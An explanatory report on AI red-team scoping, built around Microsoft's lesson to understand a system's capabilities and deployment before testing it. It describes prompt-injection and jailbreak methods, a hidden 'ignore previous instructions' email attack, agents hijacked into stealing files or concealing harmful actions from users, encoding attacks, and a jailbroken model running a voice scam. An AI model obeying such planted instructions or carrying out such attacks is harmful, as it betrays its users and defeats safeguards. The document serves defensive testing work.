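# Understanding what an AI system can do and where it is deployed before red teaming it

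## What the lesson says and where it comes from

Red teaming an AI system means probing it for harmful failures, acting as an attacker or an ordinary user, so that its makers can fix them before anyone gets hurt. The name comes from the Cold War. Ray writes in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 Microsoft feature, that the US Defense Department held exercises in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the United States and its allies. Cybersecurity specialists later adopted the term for people who attack their own side's computers to find vulnerabilities, and AI developers took it from them.

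Practitioners still disagree about what "red teaming" covers. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, two practitioners who worked at outsourcing firms described it as a security job in which they stood in for malicious hackers to find technical flaws. Others stressed preventing harmful content. Microsoft's definition of AI red teaming covers both security vulnerabilities and safety risks that could harm users. No team can test everything under so broad a definition, so someone has to decide what to leave out. Microsoft's own red team gives advice on that decision in the first of its eight lessons: "Understand what the system can do and where it is applied."

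### The team and its record

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018. The eight lessons come from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a paper that Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) based on the team's experience. Microsoft reported when the paper came out that the team had carried out more than 80 operations, or testing campaigns, on more than 100 products by October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were AI apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins (add-ons that give an assistant extra functions) and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for assistants that work inside other software.

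Bullwinkel and colleagues count bare models among their 100 products, and they use "system" sometimes for anything under test and sometimes only for applications. This report distinguishes three terms. A *model* is the trained network alone, which testers usually reach through a developer interface (API). A *product* is an application built around a model, as users encounter it, with its instructions, filters, tools and data. A *system* is whatever the team is testing, whether model or product.

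By that count, about three quarters of the items on the team's list were products in the narrower sense. A team that tested mostly products was likely to conclude that the application matters, and a laboratory that mainly sells access to models might have drawn a different first lesson. The field as a whole may focus more on models. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that most testers look for flaws in models and overlook what surrounds them.

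The lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* are professional advice based on experience. An earlier version of the paper, listed at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference with Lesson 1 in the same words, described its contents as "qualitative insights". Bullwinkel and colleagues do not compare operations that started from harms with operations that started from attacks, so the case for Lesson 1 rests on reasoning and examples. Microsoft left Lesson 1 out of the three "takeaways" it picked for business leaders, but the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *On Generative AI Security*, thought the full list of eight lessons was more useful than those three. Microsoft's red team has since worked at a faster pace, with more than 100 operations in 2025 alone, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

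### Five parts of a failure

The lesson relies on a scheme the team uses to write up its findings. This scheme, which the paper calls an ontology, breaks any failure into five parts. Two of the paper's case studies fit the scheme as follows.

| Part | What the team records | Video-processing application | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | An application that uses generative AI to process video | A model that turns text into pictures |
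| Actor | The person the team imitates | A hostile user | An ordinary user |
| Techniques | The methods and steps that lead to the failure | Uploading a malicious video file | Asking for a secretary talking to a boss, with no mention of gender |
| Weakness | The flaw that lets it happen | An outdated video component that an attacker can use to send requests inside the company's network | Bias in the model |
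| Impact | The harm that follows | Access to internal resources and higher privileges | Pictures that reinforce the stereotype of female secretaries and male bosses |

Nobody in the last column intends harm. People with a security background are most likely to miss this feature of the scheme, because a security red team by definition plays the enemy. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the actor may be a well-meaning person who runs into the failure by accident. Another of their cases concerns a chatbot's replies to a user in distress, which a plan that lists only attackers will not test. Siva Kumar, writing in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, gives the example of people turning to a copilot for comfort after losing a pet. He warns that a system not properly tested for such conversations could deepen the distress or give bad medical advice.

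Two common techniques are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions, hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, that the model then follows. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes prompt injection more broadly, as malicious input that tries to override safeguards, which would also cover jailbreaks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates the two, classing jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack and putting indirect prompt injection in its own class. The distinction is useful when planning a test because a user who types a jailbreak is the attacker, while a user whose assistant reads an email containing an injection is usually the victim.

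### What Lesson 1 claims

The lesson is to find out what an AI system can do and where it is deployed before red teaming it. In explaining the lesson, Bullwinkel and colleagues make three claims about how to use this information, and a reader can accept one of them without accepting the others.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a red team should start from the impact and work backward, because this makes its findings more likely to be connected to real risks. Impact comes last in the five-part scheme because it comes last in time. When planning, however, the team first asks what harm could follow, then traces how some actor could cause it, and only then picks its techniques. What the system can do and where people use it suggest what the harms might be. With an assistant that summarises email, for instance, the team might start from stolen data. Running a stock of known jailbreaks and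 reporting which ones got through would produce a list of successes with no indication of how much any of them matters.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also claim that a model's capabilities determine which attacks and harms are worth testing. Their example is base64, a way of writing any text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. An attacker can encode a forbidden request in base64 to get it past a model's safety training, but this works only if the model can decode the string. They call a model that can't *capability-constrained*, and think that testing it with advanced encodings would probably waste resources. By the same reasoning, they suggest that a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of biological or chemical weapons may not need to be tested for giving that knowledge away. Even a useful capability such as following instructions well can matter for testing, since a model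 that does what users ask may also do what a jailbreak asks. The team noticed that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions.

This second claim is the riskiest part of the lesson because in practice it lets teams skip tests. A team that underestimates a system will skip attacks that might have worked, and its results won't reveal the mistake, whereas overestimating the system only wastes a few days on pointless attacks. How well a model's size predicts its weaknesses needs to be measured.

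Finally, Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that a system's impact depends largely on its application, not on its capability alone. The same language model could help someone write fiction or summarise patient records in a hospital. Language models sometimes make things up. An invented detail in a short story is harmless and may even be welcome, but in a patient's record it could mislead whoever treats that patient next. Examining the model alone would not reveal this difference. The users matter too. In its announcement of the paper, Microsoft notes that business customers face different risks from consumers, and that a specialised audience such as healthcare needs its own approach.

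The word "largely" matters because some harms can occur in nearly every application of a model. Siva Kumar writes that before a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) reaches customers, his team makes sure it cannot produce a recipe for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. A tester can see why that matters without knowing whether the model will be used in a writing aid or a hospital. So the third claim is strongest for everyday failures such as invented facts, and weaker for knowledge that would be dangerous for anyone to have.

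Bullwinkel and colleagues also conclude that a system does not need to be state-of-the-art to do harm. The claim about capability therefore doesn't mean that a weak model needs hardly any testing. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) recalls the case of Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on it, and the airline was held responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The chatbot caused this harm without any attack or special ability, because it was on an airline's website, where customers would take its answers as the airline's own.

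### Why the team came to this view

In its early years the team had a narrower job. Siva Kumar recalls a 2016 demonstration in which researchers fooled an image-recognition system into taking a panda for a gibbon. A tester of such a system knows beforehand that failure means a wrong label, and the interesting work lies in finding ways to cause one. His team built tools and a catalogue of failures on that assumption. In 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, the team got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, and by his account the tools, the catalogue and the procedures all stopped working. The team had to ask again who the attacker was and what kinds of impact an attack could have. He told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and other advanced attackers; one of the characters his team now regularly plays is "a teenager with a potty mouth".

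Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work widened because the technology changed. Models gained new abilities, some of which brought harms that nobody had been testing for. A fluent language model can persuade, for example, so the team examined whether one could run a scam by itself when connected to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. Models that accept new kinds of input can also be attacked in new ways. The team found that a model that accepts images would refuse a request for advice on identity theft but comply when the instructions appeared as text laid over an image. Some models then became agents, which use tools to take actions such as sending email or running code. Access to tools gives an attacker more targets and makes a successful attack more damaging, because an agent may pay out a refund or change a database rather than just say something false.

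Each of these changes multiplied the number of tests a team could run, while Microsoft was also releasing many more products that needed testing. A fixed checklist of attacks might have been enough for image classifiers, but it could not cover systems that could fail in open-ended ways. Teams needed a way to choose which tests to run, and asking first what harm a system could cause gives them one.

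The need to understand a system before red teaming it has grown since the paper appeared. According to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, risk increasingly depends on how developers combine models and tools and what permissions they grant. Evaluations of individual models are less effective at catching problems in how these parts interact, the report says. More than 30% of the sensitive-use cases the company reviewed between July 2025 and June 2026 involved agents. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* added alignment failures (a model pursuing something other than what its makers intended) and language-specific harms to the list of things the team now has to consider.

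### Two lessons that sit close to it

Lesson 2 in the same paper is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system." A gradient here shows how small changes to the input would shift the model's output, and computing one normally requires access to the model's inner workings. In the team's experience, simple methods such as handwritten prompts often work better against a whole product than elaborate algorithms do against the underlying model alone. Siva Kumar adds that his team searched jailbreak forums on Reddit, Discord and elsewhere and found plenty of popular handwritten jailbreaks, but none of the computer-generated strings that researchers append to prompts to defeat safety filters. This is fair evidence about hobbyists but weaker evidence about well-funded attackers, who have little reason to post their methods.

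Lesson 1 is about what is worth attacking, while Lesson 2 is about how to attack. Readers confuse them because both involve looking at the whole system. A team could follow Lesson 2 by typing crude jailbreaks into a finished recipe app until it swore, and learn almost nothing important. Another team could start from a grave harm, as Lesson 1 advises, and find that the only plausible way to cause it required a sophisticated attack.

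Lesson 3 is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark tests many models on the same fixed set of questions and scores the answers in the same way, so that people can compare the results. The fixed set covers only harms somebody has already thought of, usually without reference to a particular use. The automated scam would fit badly into such a set, because the danger lay in joining a persuasive model to speech software. Lesson 1 is also about context, and a team that took it seriously would not treat a good benchmark score as proof that a hospital's record summariser was safe. The team might still want the score, because fixed test items can help to show whether a model knows enough chemistry to be dangerous, or can decode base64 at all.

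## Starting from the harm that could follow where the system is used

Bullwinkel and colleagues give only a few sentences to working backward from impact, and anyone planning a test needs more detail. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) includes a bank of questions for planners, and some of them help fill in the steps.

1. Describe the use. Write down what people will do with the product, who they are, whose data it reads and what it can change. Record the version and the safeguards already in place, because a result for one version may not hold for the next.
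2. List the impacts, each as something that happens to somebody. "A patient gets a drug she is allergic to" is an impact. "Hallucination" is a weakness.
3. Rank the impacts by severity (how badly one person suffers, and whether anyone can put it right) and by reach (how many people it could happen to).
4. Name the actors who could bring each impact about, including people who mean no harm.
5. Trace the paths. Start at the impact and ask what has to happen just before it, then before that, until the path arrives at something an actor does.
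6. Turn each path into a test, and decide what will count as a failure before running it.

These steps make up *scoping*, the process of deciding which harms, actors and paths to test, and how thoroughly. The order can change, since a test often reveals an impact that nobody had listed.

Teams tend to skip ranking the possible harms and then treat every successful attack alike. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) shows how much the harm from successful attacks can vary. CAISI, a centre within NIST, hid instructions in material that an agent would read and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim under a stated scoring rule. Its five malicious tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to sending out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%. The file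 theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage than the harmless email. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was both dangerous and easy.

### Why the place of use matters

The first two steps give different results for the writing assistant and the summariser of patient records, even when both run on the same model. The hospital's list of impacts might include an invented dose, a missing allergy and a mix-up between two patients' notes, while an invented fact hardly belongs on the writing assistant's list. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the difference in risk as obvious and offer no measurements.

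In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how far the safety of an answer depends on who reads it. They put 48 questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts and free of personal details, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile, so that only the information about the user changed between the two scores.

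Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe") on average. With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, they scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for all three models and both subjects. GPT-5's financial advice dropped from 5.04 to 3.22, and Gemini's health advice from 5.06 to 2.88. For users with low vulnerability, GPT-5's financial advice rose to 5.76, so the score without a profile was too low for some users and much too high for others.

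One profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The model was asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. It recommended a calorie deficit, weigh-ins once or twice a week and a waist measurement every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in her. The model mentioned disordered eating only in its last line.

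Users might protect themselves by saying more about their situation. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding as many as five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the average gap between the two scores narrowed from 1.86 points to 0.75 for GPT-5 on finance questions, but only from 2.22 to 1.44 for Claude Sonnet 4 on health questions.

There is reason to doubt the size of these gaps. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the judge against human experts. Their instructions also allowed the judge, when it had a profile, to take a point off for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources, which may account for part of the drop. Some of the harms are also debatable. In another of their cases, a gig worker with $3,500 of credit card debt asks about a small inheritance. They fault the model for suggesting a savings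 account while he decides, although the same answer goes on to recommend paying off expensive debt. The anorexia case is much harder to dismiss, and it alone shows that a planner has to know who the users are before deciding what counts as a failure.

### An email assistant, worked through

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate their five-part scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer hides text in a message to the user, telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. The table shows the steps for that attack and for a harm that needs no attacker, which Bullwinkel and colleagues don't discuss for this product. Suppose an employer gives the assistant to its staff, and busy people read the summary instead of the emails.

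| Step | A malicious link | A vital omission |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | The user clicks the link, and the scammer steals data or installs malware | The user misses a legal deadline or a safety warning |
| Severity and reach | Severe: one click may expose a whole company, and a scammer can write to every employee | From trivial to severe, depending on the user's job; it could happen to anyone on any day |
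| Actor | A scammer | A colleague who writes an ordinary email, and a user who trusts the summary |
| Path | The scammer sends hidden text; the assistant obeys it; the link appears in the summary; the user clicks | The vital sentence sits low in a long thread; the assistant leaves it out; the user never opens the thread |
| Weakness | The model struggles to tell its developer's instructions from the text of an email | The model misjudges what matters to this reader |
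| Test | Send a test account many versions of the hidden text, and keep rewriting the ones that fail | Plant one vital sentence in each of many realistic inboxes, varying its wording and position |
| Failure | The summary shows a link that the user can click | Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell what to do, or by when |
| Amount of testing | As much effort as a determined scammer might make | Enough runs to rule out a failure rate that users could not accept |

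A team that traces the whole path to the click keeps testing after the injection has made the model obey the hidden text. It also checks, for example, whether the product strips links from summaries and whether the company's browser blocks the site. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, so these later stages matter.

Testing with a collection of jailbreaks and injections would never reveal the omission. Finding it requires someone who knows the users' work, because a filing date that a lawyer must not miss doesn't matter to a designer copied on the same thread.

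### How many runs a test needs

A generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single run may not show how it usually responds. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and treated the majority result as correct. A single run matched that result for 92.5% of prompts and would have misjudged the rest.

Clean results need more care than failures. Suppose the email assistant drops a vital sentence with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

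*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5.8%, so a team that has seen 50 good summaries in a row still can't rule out a failure in every 17 or so. When *n* runs all succeed and *n* is large, the limit is close to 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, and a single failure among them would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

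Most published safety tests fall short of this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to eight public sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that produced harmful output once in a thousand times would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT.

The failure rate a team has to rule out depends on how severe the harm would be and how often the system is used. A hospital that makes 10,000 summaries a year and can accept at most ten dangerous omissions needs a rate below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure to show. With 100,000 summaries and the same tolerance, it needs 30,000. For a writing assistant whose users don't mind an invented fact in one story out of twenty, 59 are enough. A hospital that can't do 30,000 runs could have a nurse check the summaries or limit the assistant to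 less critical records.

The runs also have to resemble real use. Summarising one inbox 3,000 times measures the failure rate only for that inbox. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a paper on predicting how risk grows with the scale of deployment, suggests building test sets from past usage or running a small beta test.

This arithmetic works for accidents because nobody chooses ordinary emails to make the assistant fail, so tomorrow's emails will be roughly like those in the test. It sets no limit on what an attacker can do, because an attacker looks for inputs that make the assistant fail, retries them and sends whatever works. When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. In a separate exercise, red teamers wrote new attacks specifically for the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest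 older attack had succeeded 11% of the time against this same model, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that the red teamers had not used in developing it.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) also distinguishes between observing no successful attacks and guaranteeing a success rate. It adds that a reported 0%, without the number of attempts or a rounding rule, doesn't even establish that no attacks succeeded. When the concern is hostile actors, a team does better to report which attacks it tried, how long it spent adapting them and what resources it had.

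### Starting from impacts or from a list of techniques

Many teams start with a list of known attacks, rather than possible harms, and run it against each product. Others start with a checklist of failures, such as the one Microsoft published for agents in 2026, or with a product's written safety specification.

With a list of techniques, a team can run the same attacks on every new version and see what has changed, and a newcomer can run them as well as a veteran. Because the tester doesn't decide beforehand which harm to look for, the attacks can also expose one that nobody imagined. For example, an encoding trick tried routinely on the email assistant might bring up another employee's messages. But if forty jailbreaks succeed, the team still can't tell from that which to fix first.

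Bullwinkel and colleagues report their experience but offer no comparison, so the evidence has to come from other research, which is only indirectly relevant.

Some evidence favours naming the harm. In their 2024 review of six public exercises, Feffer and colleagues found that organisers often gave testers a broad brief in the hope of varied results. Testers had little time, often 30 to 50 minutes per task, and sometimes kept returning to one area because harmful output came easily there, so harms that took longer to produce could go untested. The review also gives an argument for a broad brief, which is that specific instructions bias testers toward what the organisers already had in mind.

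In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real sets of instructions to name a harm at three levels of detail, gave them to an attacking model, and ran 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad area such as physical harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one such as loss of life, and 17.3% when they added a specific harm. The effect varied with the model and the harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best. Against GLM-5.2, the largest model tested, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to about 5% when the instructions named loss of life, and it stayed there when they specified making the poison ricin. Feffer and colleagues attributed the drop to the model's refusals.

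So a precise brief can lead attackers to target what the system is best defended against. This is some evidence against starting from a narrowly defined harm, but it isn't strong, because the attackers were models rather than people and the success rate counts trivial and grave successes equally. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7% against 14.4%), but the examples came with particular templates, so something else in those templates may explain the difference. A planner might reasonably name the harm, give an example or two, and let the tester decide how to attack.

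Sorting attacks by victim can also reveal differences that an overall success rate hides. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in places such as product reviews on a simulated shopping site, then tested four combinations of agent and model on it. Overall success rates for the planted instructions ranged from 42% to 69%. Attacks on sellers worked most often. Attacks on shoppers worked about half the time and usually left the shopping task intact, so a shopper who received the right item would have had no reason to suspect anything. The experiment shows the value of recording impacts, but not whether a team finds more by starting from them.

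A direct comparison wouldn't be hard to arrange. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes one for a related method. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) comes from safety engineering and starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid. In the proposed pilot, one or two people would apply it to a single threat, compare the hazards they found with those found by current techniques, and weigh the new hazards and their severity against the resources used. Two red teams could run a similar comparison on one product. Until somebody does, it makes sense to spend most of the time on ranked impacts and to use a standard list of attacks at the end to catch anything the team missed.

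### How scoping goes wrong

The easiest mistake to spot is a plan that treats every actor as an enemy. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces this habit to the field's origins in the military and security, where people learned to see harm as something hostile actors impose. Few of the 17 practitioners in China interviewed for *Organization Matters* drew on research about users. One said his company did bring users into its red team, but it picked aggressive ones and assigned them to attack.

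Such plans miss the kind of harm Microsoft tested for in its case of the distressed user. The team held long conversations with chatbots in the role of someone who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or spoke of self-harm. These conversations involved no attack, and a reply could do damage without containing any forbidden content, so the testers needed another way to recognise failure. With experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, they began writing guidelines that pair each scenario with examples of acceptable and risky replies and grade the possible harm to the user. The write-up still reflects a security mindset, since it files the conversations under "Defense Evasion" although a grieving user isn't trying to evade anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it.

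The list of harms can also be incomplete. A practitioner at a social media platform told the *Organization Matters* interviewers that his four-person team divided up a fixed list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Such a team can report that its keywords are under control, but it has no evidence about anything else. Feffer, Qian and colleagues argue more generally that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms not named in its instructions. Two signs of this problem are a report in which every finding fits a category chosen before testing, and a run of complaints after launch that match nothing in the plan.

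Gender bias in generated images is easy to leave off a list because no single picture, such as one of a female secretary, is a failure. The harm lies in the proportions, so Microsoft's testers generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand. Fifty images are enough to expose a strong skew. If 40 of the 50 secretaries were women, the model's true share of women would probably lie between two thirds and nine tenths. Telling a mild bias from an even split would take many more images.

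The last mistake is to report a success rate when nobody can say who would suffer. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* gave vague, inconsistent answers when asked whom their testing was meant to protect, including people who are easily taken in, teenagers, and "only consumers" of the company's own shopping platform. Anyone judging a finished test can pick a finding and ask the team who gets hurt and what has to happen first.

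## Finding out what the system can do

An actor can use a system to cause harm only if the system can do its part at every step. A team that has ranked harms by where the system is used can therefore shorten its plan by removing paths that require an ability the system lacks.

In examples from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an attack written in base64 fails if the model can't read base64. A model with little information about weapons may comply with a request about them but can offer little help. Models that follow instructions better may be easier to jailbreak, though the paper doesn't give jailbreak rates for the different sizes of Phi-3.

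Ability can thus change how often an attack succeeds, and it can also change how much damage a success does. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm when it does, then

expected harm per attempt = *p* × *h*

Bullwinkel and colleagues discuss both the probability that an attack succeeds (*p*) and the harm it does if it succeeds (*h*) under capability, but a planner has to separate them because one can fall while the other rises. If a new model halves *p* and makes *h* ten times as large, its attack success rate looks better than the old model's, but the expected harm per attempt is five times as high.

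### How often attacks succeed

If skill at following instructions made models easier to jailbreak, attacks should succeed more often on larger models. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 59 small open models from 15 families, ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They asked each model 70 harmful questions, both directly and through 11 jailbreak methods, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful.

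A model's size was almost unrelated to its average attack success rate. The rank correlation was +0.11, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A correlation of +1 would mean that every larger model was easier to break, and −1 that every larger model was harder. But for two methods that depend on the model making sense of an elaborate prompt, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, which are unlikely to be due to chance.

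Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, complied less often with plain harmful requests (a correlation of −0.71), but two of the elaborate attacks worked on them more often (+0.54 and +0.55). Averaging over all the methods cancels out much of this, which is probably why the average is so close to zero.

MobiLlama, a model with 1 billion parameters, is an example of a capability-constrained model. A multi-turn attack worked on it for only 9% of the questions, but it gave a harmful answer to 64% when Wang and colleagues simply asked. The model families that best resisted complex attacks also gave the replies least relevant to what the attacker wanted, which suggests that they failed to follow the attack rather than refused. Elaborate attacks on such a model are therefore mostly a waste of time, as Bullwinkel and colleagues thought. But a team that skipped jailbreak testing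 altogether for this reason would miss a model that complies with most harmful requests.

Differences in training could matter more than size. A version of the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM with an extra round of training on preferred answers responded harmfully to 46% of the direct requests, compared with 19% for the version without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra round rewarded helpfulness and weakened refusals. They also tested two versions of Phi-3-mini that are the same size but differ in how much text they can take in at once. Across three attacks that use long prompts, the average success rate was 23% for the version with the shorter limit and 37% for the other. This fits the idea that a useful ability can make a model easier to attack, although the test did not compare Phi-3 models of different sizes. Most of these comparisons are observational, since developers rarely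 disclose everything that differs between two models.

Among the leading commercial models, too, ability is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. They planted instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material the agents would read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

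Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack, but a correlation that strong would appear about 30% of the time even if there were no real relation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi. Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted attacks better, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. The participants chose what to attack, and a few skilled ones produced a large share of the successes, so the broad ordering is more reliable than the exact rates.

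*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) is a smaller comparison of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 250 prompts for each. The correlation between model size and attack success was −0.64, again not statistically significant. Llama 3.2, the smallest at 3 billion, gave at least partly harmful answers to 31% of the prompts, compared with 17% and 18% for two Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 62% for Mistral with 7 billion. The scoring is weak because the judge, Phi-4, was also one of the seven models tested, and a non-expert labeller found much lower rates of harm than Phi-4 did in a preliminary check. When Niloy and Rahaman used a cruder judge, a different model ranked as the most vulnerable.

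One of their results is relevant to the base64 example. The 3-billion-parameter model gave at least partly harmful answers to 60% of requests disguised by encodings and similar means, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so for 62%. A planner judging by size alone might have skipped those tests for the smaller model. The harm was usually slight, since the judge rated only 7% of all the answers to disguised requests as fully harmful.

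With 13 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to stand out from chance, and with seven models it has to reach about 0.79. The competition and the seven-model comparison therefore can't rule out a moderate relation. A planner can conclude from all three that size doesn't predict which of two models attackers will break more often, though it gives some hint of whether a model can follow an attack that demands skill. Testing the skill itself is better and takes a few minutes. A tester can encode a harmless sentence and ask the model to decode it, or ask a harmless question in the language an attacker might use.

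### How much damage a success does

Getting past a model's refusals doesn't guarantee a useful answer. A jailbreak can leave the model so busy with a strange format or role that it performs worse than usual, a loss that researchers call the *jailbreak tax*. As a share of normal performance, it is

(accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without the jailbreak

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance five Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think as long as possible, and still beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every set. The stronger models lost less partly because they could read disguised questions that Haiku could not. The strongest jailbreak reduced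 Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

So a more capable model has more capability for an attacker to exploit, and it loses less of it when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making its answers worse. All four researchers work at Anthropic and tested only its models. They used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the filters now in use. The loss in performance may also be much higher on longer tasks. In an early trial on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40% on average.

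The researchers asked every question in ten different styles and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. No style was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. A tester who asks only once may get a poor answer because of the phrasing, and wrongly write in the plan that the model can't do the task.

Weak models, by contrast, often gave little useful information when they complied with harmful requests. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one small TinyLlama model complied with 67% of direct requests, but when asked how to hurt people, it repeated generic phrases about using a sharp object. Other weak models' harmful answers were also repetitive. This supports the suggestion that a small model may not need testing for weapons knowledge, provided someone has first checked what information it can provide. The same model still needs testing for abuse and bad advice, because a crude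 reply can hurt a user in distress.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an automated scam that was dangerous because of what the model could do. The team jailbroke a state-of-the-art language model into accepting the scammer's aim and gave it information about persuasion techniques. With readily available speech software that even controlled its tone of voice, the model could hold a spoken conversation with a victim, who might lose money or have their identity stolen. A less persuasive model might have accepted the same aim without being able to fool anyone.

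The case study includes no trial on people and no comparison with a weaker model, so how much the model's ability added is unknown. The team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training. The team's five-part scheme has no category for the persuasive skill that made the failure matter, and other teams using the scheme would benefit from adding one.

### How soon a decision to skip a test goes out of date

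*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes an attack that produced only gibberish from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 but worked on newer models, which had gained the ability the attack requires.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has recorded a larger jump, this time in what a model can do for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. Both of these OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its last run. By the earlier calculation for clean test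 runs, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 78%.

Some of the test conditions made the attack harder for the models, and others made it easier. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose design had gone through a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. But nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get them to do.

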